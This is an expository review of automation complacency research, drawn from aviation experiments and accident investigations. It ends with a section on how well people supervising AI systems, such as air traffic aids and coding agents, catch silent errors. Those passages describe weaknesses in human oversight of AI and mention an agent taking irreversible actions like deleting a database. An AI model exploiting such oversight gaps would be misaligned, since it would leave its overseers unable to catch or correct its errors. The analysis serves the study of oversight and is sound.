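The main obstacle is deciding how bad an undetected failure is. Suppose that an autopilot develops a fault without warning once in 10,000 flight hours. If a second of undetected failure is ten times as bad as the effort of a look, the cost model gives a best interval of about 45 minutes. If it is a thousand times as bad, the interval is four and a half minutes. Both are far too long on approach, where a few seconds can matter. A missed failure also harms the passengers, so a rate of looking that suits the pilot may not suit them.

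The AutoCAMS participants were students with a few hours of training, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory study has to compress into hours what normally develops over months and years. After years of faultless automation, pilots might check much less than these students did, or professional habits might keep them checking. The experiments show that people can check too little to verify a machine's output and that this makes them more likely to accept its mistakes, but they cannot show that pilots check too little.

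Pilots who open the right reading but fail to take it in give more reason to worry than pilots who look less often. An optimal rate of checking might justify looking less often, but it doesn't excuse this error, and professional experience may not prevent it. Some pilots in Mosier's simulations remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. They may have made the same error as the students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow.

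## What accident reports can and cannot show

Nearly all the experiments concentrated their failures in a few hours, so they don't show what happens in ordinary operations. Accident investigators study ordinary operations, where people have every reason to pay attention. To call a missed failure complacency, investigators would have to show that the crew checked the automation less often than some standard requires. Flight recorders store speeds, switch positions and voices, but not where anyone looked, so investigators usually have to infer from the outcome how often the crew checked.

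### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009 a Boeing 737-800 stalled while approaching Amsterdam and hit a field 1.5 kilometres short of the runway. Nine people died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010). The autothrottle took its height from the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground and wrongly read −8 feet. As the aircraft descended from 2,000 feet, the autothrottle entered a mode meant for the moments before touchdown and cut the engines to idle. The right-hand autopilot was receiving the correct height and kept the aircraft on the approach path, raising the nose as the speed fell.

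The captain's display showed the −8 feet, and both pilots' displays showed the autothrottle mode, "RETARD", for about 80 seconds before the stall warning. Twenty-four seconds before the warning, the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots. At 126 knots the frame of the speed display changed colour and began to flash. Meanwhile the captain was reading out the landing checklist and instructing the first officer, who was new to the 737. A third pilot, on board as an extra safeguard during this training, was dealing with the cabin crew.

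For most of those 80 seconds, the crew wanted idle power. Air traffic control had turned them towards the runway so late that they were above the approach path and had to descend and slow down at the same time. The word RETARD also appears in a normal descent mode. The pilots' manuals did not explain that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter even when the right autopilot was controlling the aircraft.

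The Dutch Safety Board attributed the stall to "a failure of monitoring the airspeed and pitch attitude" and a mishandled recovery. It said the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. The Board also commissioned a study of the crew's actions from Sidney Dekker, a specialist in human error. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) used the same recordings but drew a different conclusion. He found no persuasive evidence that the approach was rushed, and called the accident an automation surprise. The aircraft slowed down as the crew expected, but then kept slowing. To catch the fault, they had to notice that something had not happened, which is harder than noticing a change.

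The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts. Nobody responded to the falling speed for 24 seconds, so the crew fell short of their duty to watch their speed on an approach. But the recordings cannot show whether the pilots looked at the speed less often than they would have while working the thrust levers themselves.

### Sriwijaya Air flight 182

On 9 January 2021 a Boeing 737-500 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021, lost height* reproduces much of the analysis by Indonesia's accident investigators, the KNKT. During the climb the autothrottle had to reduce power, but friction held the right thrust lever in place, so the autothrottle pulled the left lever back further to compensate. The uneven thrust gradually changed a commanded right turn into a roll to the left. A protective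 function disconnected the autothrottle about 30 seconds later than it should have.

The thrust levers began to separate 83 seconds before an alarm warned of excessive bank. Their positions and the engine instruments showed the difference in thrust, and the attitude display showed the wings coming level 15 seconds before the alarm. But the control wheel gave the opposite impression, because the autopilot kept it turned to the right to counter the roll. Clouds may also have hidden the horizon.

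The crew were arranging a detour around weather, talking to controllers and making routine altitude calls. During a 17-second gap between two of those calls, the aircraft went from a right bank to a left one. The investigators could not establish what the pilots were doing then. When the alarm sounded, the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and turned the wheel left for four seconds, which steepened the roll.

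The KNKT concluded that complacency and confirmation bias might have reduced the pilots' monitoring, but it had little direct evidence of either. According to Reuters' *2021 Sriwijaya air crash*, the investigators found it hard to analyse the situation in the cockpit because the recorder had not captured the captain's voice.

Comparing this crew with others is more useful. Flight data showed that the levers had separated seven times before, and the pilots the KNKT interviewed had not noticed until something else drew their attention. Pilots who flew simulator reconstructions also missed the separated levers until they scanned the engine instruments. This crew was therefore not unusual in missing the levers. Missing the roll is harder to explain, since the pilots in one set of reconstructions had time to recognise that the aircraft was off its path. However, pilots in a reconstruction probably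 expect something to go wrong.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck the seawall at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). The automation did not malfunction. The pilot flying had unintentionally put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed.

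The thrust levers stayed at idle for 70 seconds while the speed fell from 169 to 109 knots, according to Cox's article on the accident. The pilots' displays showed the speed throughout. The pilots were trying to correct a badly managed visual approach, and the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute when it passed through the proper path at about 500 feet. Nobody made the callouts due at that height. The monitoring pilot called "speed" at 90 feet, too late to recover, according to slides from the NTSB investigation.

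The NTSB listed inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the causes, along with the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of automatic speed control and the late decision to abandon the landing. It also cited the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documents described inadequately. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, the board's acting chairman said the crew "over-relied on automated systems they did not fully understand".

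That remark combines two explanations, too much trust in the autothrottle and mode confusion. If the crew had trusted the autothrottle less, they might have checked the speed sooner. If they had understood HOLD, they would have known that nothing was controlling the speed, however much they trusted the equipment. The monitoring was poor, but the accident cannot count as an example of the complacency effect because the autothrottle worked as designed, so there was no automation failure to detect.

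### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft and working at two screens while his colleague rested. Maintenance that night had disabled the visual warning from the control room's short-term conflict alert, and nobody had told him. The main telephone lines were also out of service, and he was trying to phone another airport about a late arrival.

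Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the airliner's crew to descend. An audible alert sounded in the control room 11 seconds later, but nobody there heard it. The collision-avoidance equipment on the two aircraft issued instructions for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller's instruction instead, so both aircraft descended. In their 2004 report, the German investigators gave the controller's late detection and the airliner's continued descent as the immediate causes. They also criticised the Swiss air traffic control company for tolerating a single controller on duty at night.

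Here the controller was watching the traffic and the alert was there to catch what he missed, the reverse of the roles in the cockpit. He may not have relied on the alert at all. If he did, he wrongly took its silence to mean there was no conflict. Closer attention to the alert could not have corrected that mistake, because a silent alert looks the same whether there is no conflict or the alert is not working. Calling this complacency would add nothing to the investigators' description.

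### Whether complacency is a folk model

In the Amsterdam study, Dekker distinguished data that were available in the cockpit from data that the crew could have observed, given their displays, knowledge and other tasks. Someone who knows that the aircraft stalled can easily pick out the falling speed, but the crew had to notice it among everything else that was happening, without knowing that it would matter. Hindsight therefore makes a missed sign look more obvious than it was, and it is easy to label the failure to see it as complacency.

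Dekker had already criticised the word in 2004, when he and Erik Hollnagel used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday explanation that people mistake for a scientific one. They argued that complacency only renames the behaviour it should explain, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Dekker and David Woods had made related criticisms in 2002.

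The Sriwijaya finding shows why the second objection matters. Pilots had reported 65 autothrottle problems on that aircraft since 2013, and the pilot flying had apparently recovered from a similar thrust split in March 2020. The KNKT suggested that this experience might not have changed the pilot's belief that the automation was reliable. That is possible, but on this reasoning a pilot can be called complacent whether or not they have seen the automation fail.

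Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008, mainly to defend situation awareness, mental workload and trust, which the critics had also called folk models. They pointed to many experiments in which researchers measured these things through behaviour, bodily responses and ratings, and they argued that all three are distinct from performance. For example, a pilot can know exactly what is happening and still fly badly.

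Complacency can be tested as an explanation when someone has measured monitoring separately from the failure. In the life-support simulations, students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened fewer of the relevant readings during earlier faults than students who caught it. The opposite result was possible and would have counted against the explanation. Accident investigators rarely have a separate record of monitoring.

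"Complacency" can still name a measured drop in detection when a task is automated. It can also describe monitoring below a stated standard, as Moray required, if there is a record of how often the person looked. It does not explain an accident when the only evidence for it is that the crew missed something. The KNKT could drop the word from its findings and still report that nobody responded as the aircraft rolled the wrong way.

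"Automation surprise" is also an explanation made after the event, and Dekker concedes that the data never fully determine why people acted as they did. His account has the advantage of naming specific features, such as the use of one word for two autothrottle modes, that researchers could change in a simulator to see whether crews do better. The choice of explanation also has practical consequences. Dekker objected that Boeing's advice after the accident amounted to telling pilots to mistrust the machine and watch it more closely, so a single faulty sensor could still cause the same problem.

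### What pilots report about themselves

Many pilots accept the term "complacency", which Dekker rejects. Wiener reported in 1981 that more than half of 100 experienced airline captains considered complacency a leading factor in accidents. The captains were mostly judging other people's accidents, so the survey shows how common the belief was but provides little evidence about whether it was right.

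In Hemant Bhana's survey, published in AeroSafety World (2010), about 270 pilots at one US airline said how often they deliberately made various checks. The table shows the share who chose the top answer, which was 86 to 100 percent of the time.

| Check | Pilots choosing the top answer |
|---|---|
| Route in the flight computer matches the flight plan or clearance | 89% |
| Automation mode is right when starting a climb or descent, or levelling off | 76% |
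| Altimeter shows that the aircraft has levelled at the assigned altitude | 67% |
| Automation mode is right after a late change such as a new runway | 54% |
| Automation mode is right after an interruption | 20% |

The last figure fits Casner and Schooler's finding that busy pilots missed most of their altitude callouts. Bhana attributes the pattern to the airline's manual, which stressed checking the route but gave very little guidance on checking the mode after an interruption. This is plausible, but pilots also know which answers match their manual, so the survey may partly have measured how well they knew the rules.

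Bhana gives a margin of error of 5.8 percentage points and extends the results to all of the airline's pilots. That margin applies only to a random sample, but the respondents were 4.5 percent of the airline's pilots, and careful pilots may be more willing to answer questions about being careful. Pilots can also be wrong about their own checking, as the false memories in Mosier's simulations showed.

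The written comments in *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010) suggest that respondents described themselves too favorably. Respondents said they treated the automation like a student or a bad co-pilot, and 85 percent said that they flew by hand as much as possible. But one respondent, who assessed other pilots for the airline, wrote that most of the pilots they flew with did not back up the automation with raw data from the instruments.

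*Automation surprise* (2017), a survey of a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, found that automation surprised each pilot about three times a year. Fewer than 10 percent of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Each pilot had an event serious enough to report only once every one to three years, which means there were three to nine surprises for each reportable event. But the pilots could count only surprises they had noticed and remembered, so the survey cannot reveal failures they did not notice.

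Incident reports have the same gap, and pilots also do not report everything they notice. Bhana based his questions on more than 560 records from ten years of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which he found by searching for terms such as "automation" and "complacency". That total depends on who chose to report and which words they used. Turkish Airlines crews filed 550 safety reports in 2008, and none mentioned radio altimeter problems, although the Dutch Safety Board found that such problems had a long history. On each of the two days before the crash, a crew had encountered a similar fault in the same aircraft. They did not report it, because it had not recurred on the return flight and nobody could reproduce it on the ground.

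### Why accident counts cannot give a miss rate

On 16 November 2026 the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a US body concerned mainly with private flying, warned pilots against relying too heavily on autopilots. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that the committee had found that automation contributed to accidents where a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground. US general aviation has about 40 accidents of this kind a year, and roughly half are fatal. The committee noted that an autopilot can hide ice, a fuel imbalance or a faulty sensor by holding the heading or altitude, much as the autopilot in the Delft simulator hid ice on the elevator.

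The warning is reasonable, but it is not evidence of a new trend, because the FAA's *CFIT/Automation Overreliance* already attributed the same finding to the committee in February 2022. Walsh also does not say how many of the accidents involved an autopilot, and that figure would be hard to interpret anyway. An autopilot that is on for most of the flying will be on in many of the accidents, whether or not it makes them more likely. Similarly, more than three-quarters of these accidents happen in daylight, but this does not show that daylight is dangerous, because most private flying takes place by day.

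The miss rate is the share of failures that people miss. Accident files contain only the missed failures that led to accidents, along with a few that crews caught but could not handle. As a hypothetical example, suppose that crews miss 500 of 10,000 failures, and that accidents follow one in 50 missed failures and one in 10,000 caught ones. About 10 of the 11 resulting accidents would involve a missed failure, even though crews missed only 5% of all failures. Accident files are therefore a poor guide to the miss rate.

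| Failures that crews miss | Accidents | Accidents in which the crew missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 91% |
| 20% | 41 | 98% |
| 50% | 100 or 101 | 99.5% |

Almost every accident involves a failure that the crew missed, whether crews miss one failure in 20 or one in two. The number of accidents rises with the miss rate, but it also depends on the number of failures. Eleven accidents could come from about 1,100 failures of which crews missed half, or from many more failures of which they missed one in 20. Even a correct miss rate would not be enough to measure the complacency effect, because that also requires the miss rate for comparable faults under manual control.

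The Amsterdam fault is a rare case in which investigators know of some of the failures that crews caught. The Dutch Safety Board described six similar events, two in the days before the crash and four after it, and all six crews landed safely. That makes one accident in seven known events, but the true proportion could be very different, because publicity about the crash may have alerted the later crews and nobody knows how many other events went unreported.

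The circumstances of those events are more informative than the count. In the four later cases, the aircraft was already on the approach path and the approach was stabilised, so an unexpected loss of power was easier to notice than on flight 1951. That crew needed to slow down and descend, and so had reason to expect the engines to be at idle.

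## What reduces missed failures, and what that says about their cause

Accident reports seldom show why a crew missed a failure, but experiments with remedies can help explain it. If people miss fewer failures after researchers change only one suspected cause, that cause probably contributes. But most remedies change several things at once, and researchers have tested only some of them by counting missed failures.

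### Returning the task to manual control

The best-supported remedy is to give the automated task back to the person for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people do the MATB tracking and fuel tasks by hand for three half-hour sessions while software monitored the engine gauges. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard took over. Comparison groups kept the automation throughout. All groups detected few automation failures in the first 40 minutes. Once the automation was back on, the first two groups detected significantly more.

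Morrison's report gives early results from this work with 18 non-pilots. In the first ten minutes back under automation, the adaptive groups caught about 60 percent of failures, while people who had never taken over caught about 30 percent. That 30-point gain was about 70 percent of the size of the complacency effect in the original MATB experiment, but it shrank over the following blocks. Experienced pilots also improved after a manual period, though their detection had fallen less under automation. In one group of eight, it had fallen only from about 70 percent by hand to 55 percent under automation.

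In a further experiment, non-pilots took over the gauges twice, with 20 minutes of automation in between, and their detection of failures stayed above its starting level. The researchers inferred that repeated manual periods could prevent poor monitoring indefinitely, but a two-hour experiment is limited evidence for that.

Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, found no lasting benefit from brief periods of manual monitoring. In each of four sessions, half of her 54 students took over the monitoring for five minutes after about 20 minutes of automation. They detected more malfunctions and responded faster during those five minutes, but the improvement disappeared when the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the effect may be less dependable than the early experiments suggested. Jones could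 also have missed a modest benefit, because each group had only nine students at each level of automation reliability.

### Why a manual period might help

Having to watch the gauges for ten minutes could restore the habit of looking at them, which would support the attention account. Avril, Cegarra and colleagues recorded where people looked during 90 minutes on a version of the MATB. People spent less and less time looking at the automated task when the automation was perfectly reliable, and more and more when it never worked. Planned manual take-overs greatly reduced both trends. This is good evidence that take-overs affect where people look, but it does not show that the extra looking improved detection, because the perfectly reliable automation had no failures to detect.

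Avril and colleagues also found that, without take-overs, people looked at the automated task less as their trust in it rose. Trust may therefore contribute to the drift in attention, even though a manual period gives people no new evidence about how well the automation works.

A manual period also gives people many more malfunctions to find, so they may expect more afterwards. Detection stayed high under variable reliability without any manual period, so frequent failures may be enough to keep it high. Researchers could test this by giving one group ten minutes of manual control and a second group ten minutes of automation that fails often.

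### What a manual period costs

The automation doesn't catch malfunctions while a person is doing the task by hand. Suppose that 16 malfunctions occur every ten minutes and the automation handles 14 of them. A person who catches 30 percent of the remaining two will miss 1.4 on average. If the same person works by hand for ten minutes and catches 75 percent of all 16, they miss four, which is 2.6 more. If their detection rate then rises to 60 percent when the automation is back on, they miss 0.6 fewer malfunctions every ten minutes than they did before. It would take more than 40 minutes at the full benefit to make up for the extra misses, and the benefit fades over time.

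A period of manual control becomes less worthwhile as the automation improves. At 99 percent reliability, making up for the extra malfunctions missed during that period would take more than 13 hours. But if the automation handles only nine of the 16 malfunctions, the person misses slightly fewer by hand than under automation. A designer could avoid most of the extra misses by leaving the software running in the background to correct whatever the person misses.

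The timing of automated help and manual control also matters. In *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn tested 24 pilots, ten of them qualified to fly on instruments, on a one-hour simulated flight with a realistic engine display. Tracking was hard in the first and last 20 minutes and easy in between. One group of eight took over engine monitoring for ten minutes in the easy phase and had an automatic altitude hold to help with tracking in the hard phases. A second group had the altitude hold when tracking was easy and monitored the engines manually when it was hard. A third group had neither.

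The group with well-timed changes detected significantly more automation failures, including in the last 20 minutes, when software was monitoring the engines again. The group with badly timed changes did no better than the group with none. Parasuraman and colleagues interpreted the improvement in the last 20 minutes as a lasting benefit of manual control. But the pilots who improved also had the altitude hold during that time, so they had less tracking to do than the pilots without it, and their spare attention alone could explain the result.

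Switching too often may also harm performance. In preliminary results in Morrison's report, a tracking task switched between manual and automatic control three to ten times in 20 minutes, and people performed worse with more switches. The decline was smaller when they controlled the switching themselves. In a 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues, 24 participants alternated between ten-minute periods of manual and automatic control and showed no lasting drop in performance when they returned to manual work.

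### Adaptive automation in air traffic control

Adaptive systems for controllers mostly aim to reduce workload. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn describe a 1997 experiment with an aid that helped controllers plan descents. Workload, measured physiologically, was lower when the aid came on only in heavy traffic than when it was always available or came on in light traffic. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, a review, describes systems that adjust how much they help a controller based on measured brain activity. Controllers performed better with these systems switched on. Neither finding shows whether controllers would catch a conflict that the aid had missed.

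Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, tested eight people on a simplified control task. Software took over part of the work when a participant fell behind on a second task, and returned it when the participant caught up. Participants understood the traffic slightly better during manual periods, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.062). The researchers seem to have treated many answers from the same eight people as independent, which would make the evidence weaker than the p-value implies.

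After taking back control, participants landed more aircraft safely if the software had been gathering or organising information than if it had been recommending decisions or handling the final part of each approach. A person who has kept making the decisions may find it easier to resume the whole job.

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), people did a simulated control task with either a lower or a higher degree of automated help with conflicts. When the automation missed a conflict, those used to less help resolved it faster. This fits the idea that involvement in the task preserves useful knowledge of the traffic. But the time to resolve a conflict includes both noticing it and deciding what to do, and only a delay in noticing would count as complacency.

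### Training and practice

If people miss failures because they divide their attention badly, training them to divide it better should help. In 2000 Ulla Metzger and colleagues trained people to shift priority between tasks. They found a trend towards less complacency, but it was too weak to show that the training worked.

Practice alone seems to do little. Singh and colleagues found in 2001 that up to 60 minutes of training did not help. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later gave 120 non-pilots ten minutes of manual practice, then either 30 or 60 minutes with the automation, and reported no benefit from the longer training.

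These results count against the idea that people miss failures mainly because the tasks are new to them. If that were the reason, practice should have made the tasks easier and freed attention for the gauges. However, an hour with mostly reliable automation also teaches people to rely on it, which might cancel out the benefit of practice.

What people practise seems to matter more than how long they practise. In the Berlin experiments, seeing failures during training helped people catch the same kind of failure. Manual practice helped the people monitoring the system in Kessel and Wickens' study, probably by teaching them how it responded. MATB participants have much less to learn about a pointer that moves away from the middle of its scale, so manual practice may help them only by changing where they look.

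### Making people accountable

In 2000 Skitka and colleagues tested whether 181 people, none of them pilots, would check an automated aid more carefully if they were held accountable for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors.

If accountability reduces misses, people must have attention or effort that they weren't using. This supports the view that they check less to save effort, since having to explain a mistake gives them more reason to avoid one. But the experiment combined accountability with a goal, because someone who has to answer for accuracy also learns that accuracy matters most. Participants might have checked just as carefully if the experimenters had given them that goal without asking them to justify anything. Separating the two would require a group with the goal but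 no accountability.

The effect of accountability may not carry over to professionals. Mosier and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in their 1998 simulation, but this did not significantly change the pilots' performance. Airline pilots already answer to their employer and the regulator, and their own lives are at stake, so a researcher can give them little extra reason to be careful. Ordering students to verify an aid's advice did not work reliably in Skitka's crew experiment either.

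### Showing people when to doubt the automation

An aid that is right 90 percent of the time is more likely to be wrong on some occasions than on others. If people knew which occasions were doubtful, they could check those more closely and save effort on the rest. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested this idea with 30 instructor pilots in a moving simulator. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence level.

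Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is some of the better evidence for any remedy, because the participants were experienced pilots and the researchers measured a dangerous outcome. The result suggests that some apparent overtrust comes from a lack of information about the case at hand.

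The method depends on the aid being less confident when it is wrong. A sensor that reports −8 feet with full confidence, like the altimeter at Amsterdam, would mislead a pilot as easily with such a display as without it. The experiment also tested only how pilots used an aid's advice, not whether they would notice a failure in a system that was giving no advice.

Much of the research on displays that reveal an automated system's reasoning or actions has the same limitation, because it studies people responding to the automation's proposals, which prompt them to check in a way that a silent failure does not. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, found that people had to respond to proposals in six of the studies it covered (35 percent). In one, participants acting as air traffic controllers accepted or rejected the automation's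 solutions to conflicts.

A person or a computer could supply that prompt by asking questions. Taylor (2019), in *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Reinforced Cue Detection Model*, had a small group of airline pilots answer questions about their situation during simulated flights. In interviews afterwards, they said the questions helped them stay aware and would be useful in an unexpected failure. Some pilots therefore find the idea acceptable, but their opinions cannot establish that the questions reduce missed failures.

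### What regulators and airlines ask for

US airline rules require a pilot who is at the controls but not flying to carry out the monitoring duties in the airline's procedures. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued guidance in 2017 on writing those duties into standard procedures. Its 2022 guidance on flightpath management covers monitoring, manual flying and the use of automation, and recommends training in all three.

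Many airlines also have policies on when pilots may or should fly by hand. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to promote manual flying after an analysis found an increase in handling errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave similar advice that year. Both agencies were mainly concerned about loss of flying skill, and a policy can preserve that skill without reducing missed failures.

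The table compares these measures with the nearest experiments that counted missed failures or related errors.

| Official measure | Closest experimental test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular manual flying | Returning gauge monitoring to manual control | Fewer misses after ten minutes by hand, but no lasting benefit after five |
| Defined monitoring duties | Making people accountable for their performance | Fewer errors among non-pilots, no significant change among airline pilots |
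| Training in monitoring | Longer practice, or practice in shifting priorities | No benefit from longer practice, and only a trend from shifting priorities |
| Cross-checking by a second pilot | Student pairs and airline crews using automated aids | No reduction in automation bias |

None of these experiments tested the official guidance, so it is based largely on accident investigations and professional judgement. The lack of direct tests is not a reason to abandon it, because clear duties and practised flying skills have other uses, and airlines have to assign duties such as watching the altitude without waiting for a perfect experiment.

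The manual-flying policies differ most from the experiments. MATB participants took back the same gauge task they later monitored, whereas a pilot who hand-flies a departure practises controlling the flight path and may learn nothing about watching the fuel system. The laboratory benefit also faded within an hour, but a long-haul pilot may fly by hand only near the beginning and end of a flight. Airliners at cruising height normally have to use automatic altitude control because the vertical spacing between them is only 1,000 feet, so handing the flight path back to the pilot every 20 minutes would be impractical for most of a long flight.

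### Fewer pilots at the controls

Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. In 2025 EASA published the conclusions of a study it had commissioned of the idea. The study found that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. The concerns included fatigue, a pilot becoming incapacitated, grogginess after waking and the loss of cross-checks between pilots.

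Most of these concerns do not depend on complacency. In the experiments on automation bias, a second person gave no protection to Mosier's professional crews or Skitka's student pairs. But both members had the same aid and may both have relied on it, so these results do not clearly support the proposal.

A second person may be more useful when the two people attend to different tasks. *Always in (partner) action*, a 2025 experiment with simulated flight tasks, found that teams did better than individuals at monitoring systems and handling communications. The benefit was especially clear when conditions encouraged the main operator to focus steadily on one task. The researchers suggest that in those conditions one person may have concentrated on tracking while the other covered the remaining tasks. They recommend making both people responsible for tasks that require a quick response to a signal.

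The result does not contradict the earlier findings, because the 2025 participants were responding to signals rather than backing up an automated monitor. It suggests that a second pilot's value depends on watching something the first pilot is neglecting. A pilot alone in the cruise would have no one to do this, and an alerting system could do it only for the problems it can detect.

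## Whether the findings apply to people supervising AI

Many plans for using AI safely depend on a person who checks its output or approves its actions. Researchers who study these arrangements often cite the aviation experiments as a reason to expect that the person will miss errors. The argument has four premises:

1. The AI system is usually right.
2. Its failures are rare.
3. The supervisor has other work to do.
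4. The evidence needed to spot a failure is available in time.

If all four premises are true, supervisors are in much the same position as the people in the MATB experiments and will probably miss failures they would have caught doing the job themselves. The fourth premise is easy to overlook. In the MATB, a displaced pointer was obvious to anyone who looked at the gauges with nothing else to do. Supervisors who look carefully and still cannot tell that the AI is wrong have a different problem, which reminders to pay attention will not solve.

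### A controller who receives proposed instructions

The control centre at Maastricht directs high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan for software to direct some of the flights there and the controller the rest. When an aircraft directed by the software comes into conflict with one directed by the controller, the software could propose a solution. Under management by consent, nothing happens until the controller accepts the proposal. Under management by exception, the software carries it out unless the controller rejects it in time. The planned software follows simple rules that imitate controllers, but an AI aid could make proposals in the same way.

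The first three premises would probably hold for such an aid. A control centre would not keep one that was often wrong, and the controller would still have other traffic to handle. The fourth holds fairly well too, because the radar screen shows the evidence. Controllers usually compare two aircraft's altitudes first, then their directions, and work out speeds only if neither rules out a conflict. Checking a proposal is also less work than searching for conflicts. Checking a new altitude for one of 17 aircraft means comparing it with at most 16 others, while checking the whole sector would mean comparing up to 136 pairs.

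But the controller may know less about the aircraft involved. In an earlier simulation with six controllers, de Rooij and colleagues noticed that the controllers seemed to pay less attention to flights they had delegated to the software. A controller who has lost track of a flight must catch up before judging a proposal, and management by exception limits the time to do so.

A wrong proposal also looks much like a right one. An instruction to climb might solve the conflict on the screen and create another with a third aircraft several minutes later. But a proposal prompts the controller to check, whereas a gauge can fail without any warning, so the experiments on false fire warnings and wrong diagnoses are a better guide to this case than the MATB experiments.

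### A person who approves a software agent's work

A software agent is an AI system that takes a goal, such as adding a feature to a program, then edits files and runs code until it marks the job as done. Its supervisor may approve each step or only the finished work.

People supervising AI agents often do other things while the agents work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Whether an agent is usually right depends on the agent and the task.

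The fourth premise is the doubtful one. Faulty code can look tidy and pass the available tests, and reading it closely may take as long as writing it. Checking everything would then use up the time the agent saved, so skipping some checks may be reasonable. However, code remains available to review, whereas a fault in the MATB disappears after ten seconds. A reviewer can spend hours on the code, provided the agent has not already done something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database.

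The system may also change, because a company can replace the model behind an agent at any time. An engine alerting system can work the same way for years. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, among other things. Changing reliability helped people in the MATB, but they met new failures every ten minutes. An update may instead make supervision worse if it moves errors to places where the supervisor has learned not to look. In the Berlin experiments, people mostly increased their checks on the function that had failed.

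### What people missed when overseeing a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the supplied checks caught in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The experimenters had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functionality.

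One silent defect was in a program that added up a customer's charges. The program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 percent. The table shows what happened to all 71.

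| Outcome | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Participant relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Participant checked only in a general way, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Participant tested a relevant requirement, but not the one that failed | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

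Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking, but they had checked the wrong thing. The five who had the evidence in front of them resemble the students in the life-support simulation who opened the right readings and still accepted a wrong diagnosis. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

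The first three premises were false in this experiment. The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so it was neither usually right nor rarely wrong, and participants had only one task at a time. MATB participants with nothing else to do caught nearly every failure, but participants in this experiment missed more than half of the silent defects. This suggests that the difficulty of checking was a bigger problem than complacency. Low stakes may also have contributed, since one participant said the tasks had not seemed worth much effort.

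Participants who rated themselves as better programmers fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17 percent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 percent and the seven advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents had no clear relationship with success. Even the advanced group is a poor substitute for licensed controllers, because it had only seven people and they rated their own skill.

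Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Looking for the defect accounts for only part of this difference, because participants who found it also had to repair it.

The experiment did not test people working unaided, so it cannot measure a complacency effect. People writing the billing function themselves might also have forgotten about refunds. A fair comparison would count how many of the same requirements programmers of similar skill missed when writing the same functions by hand.

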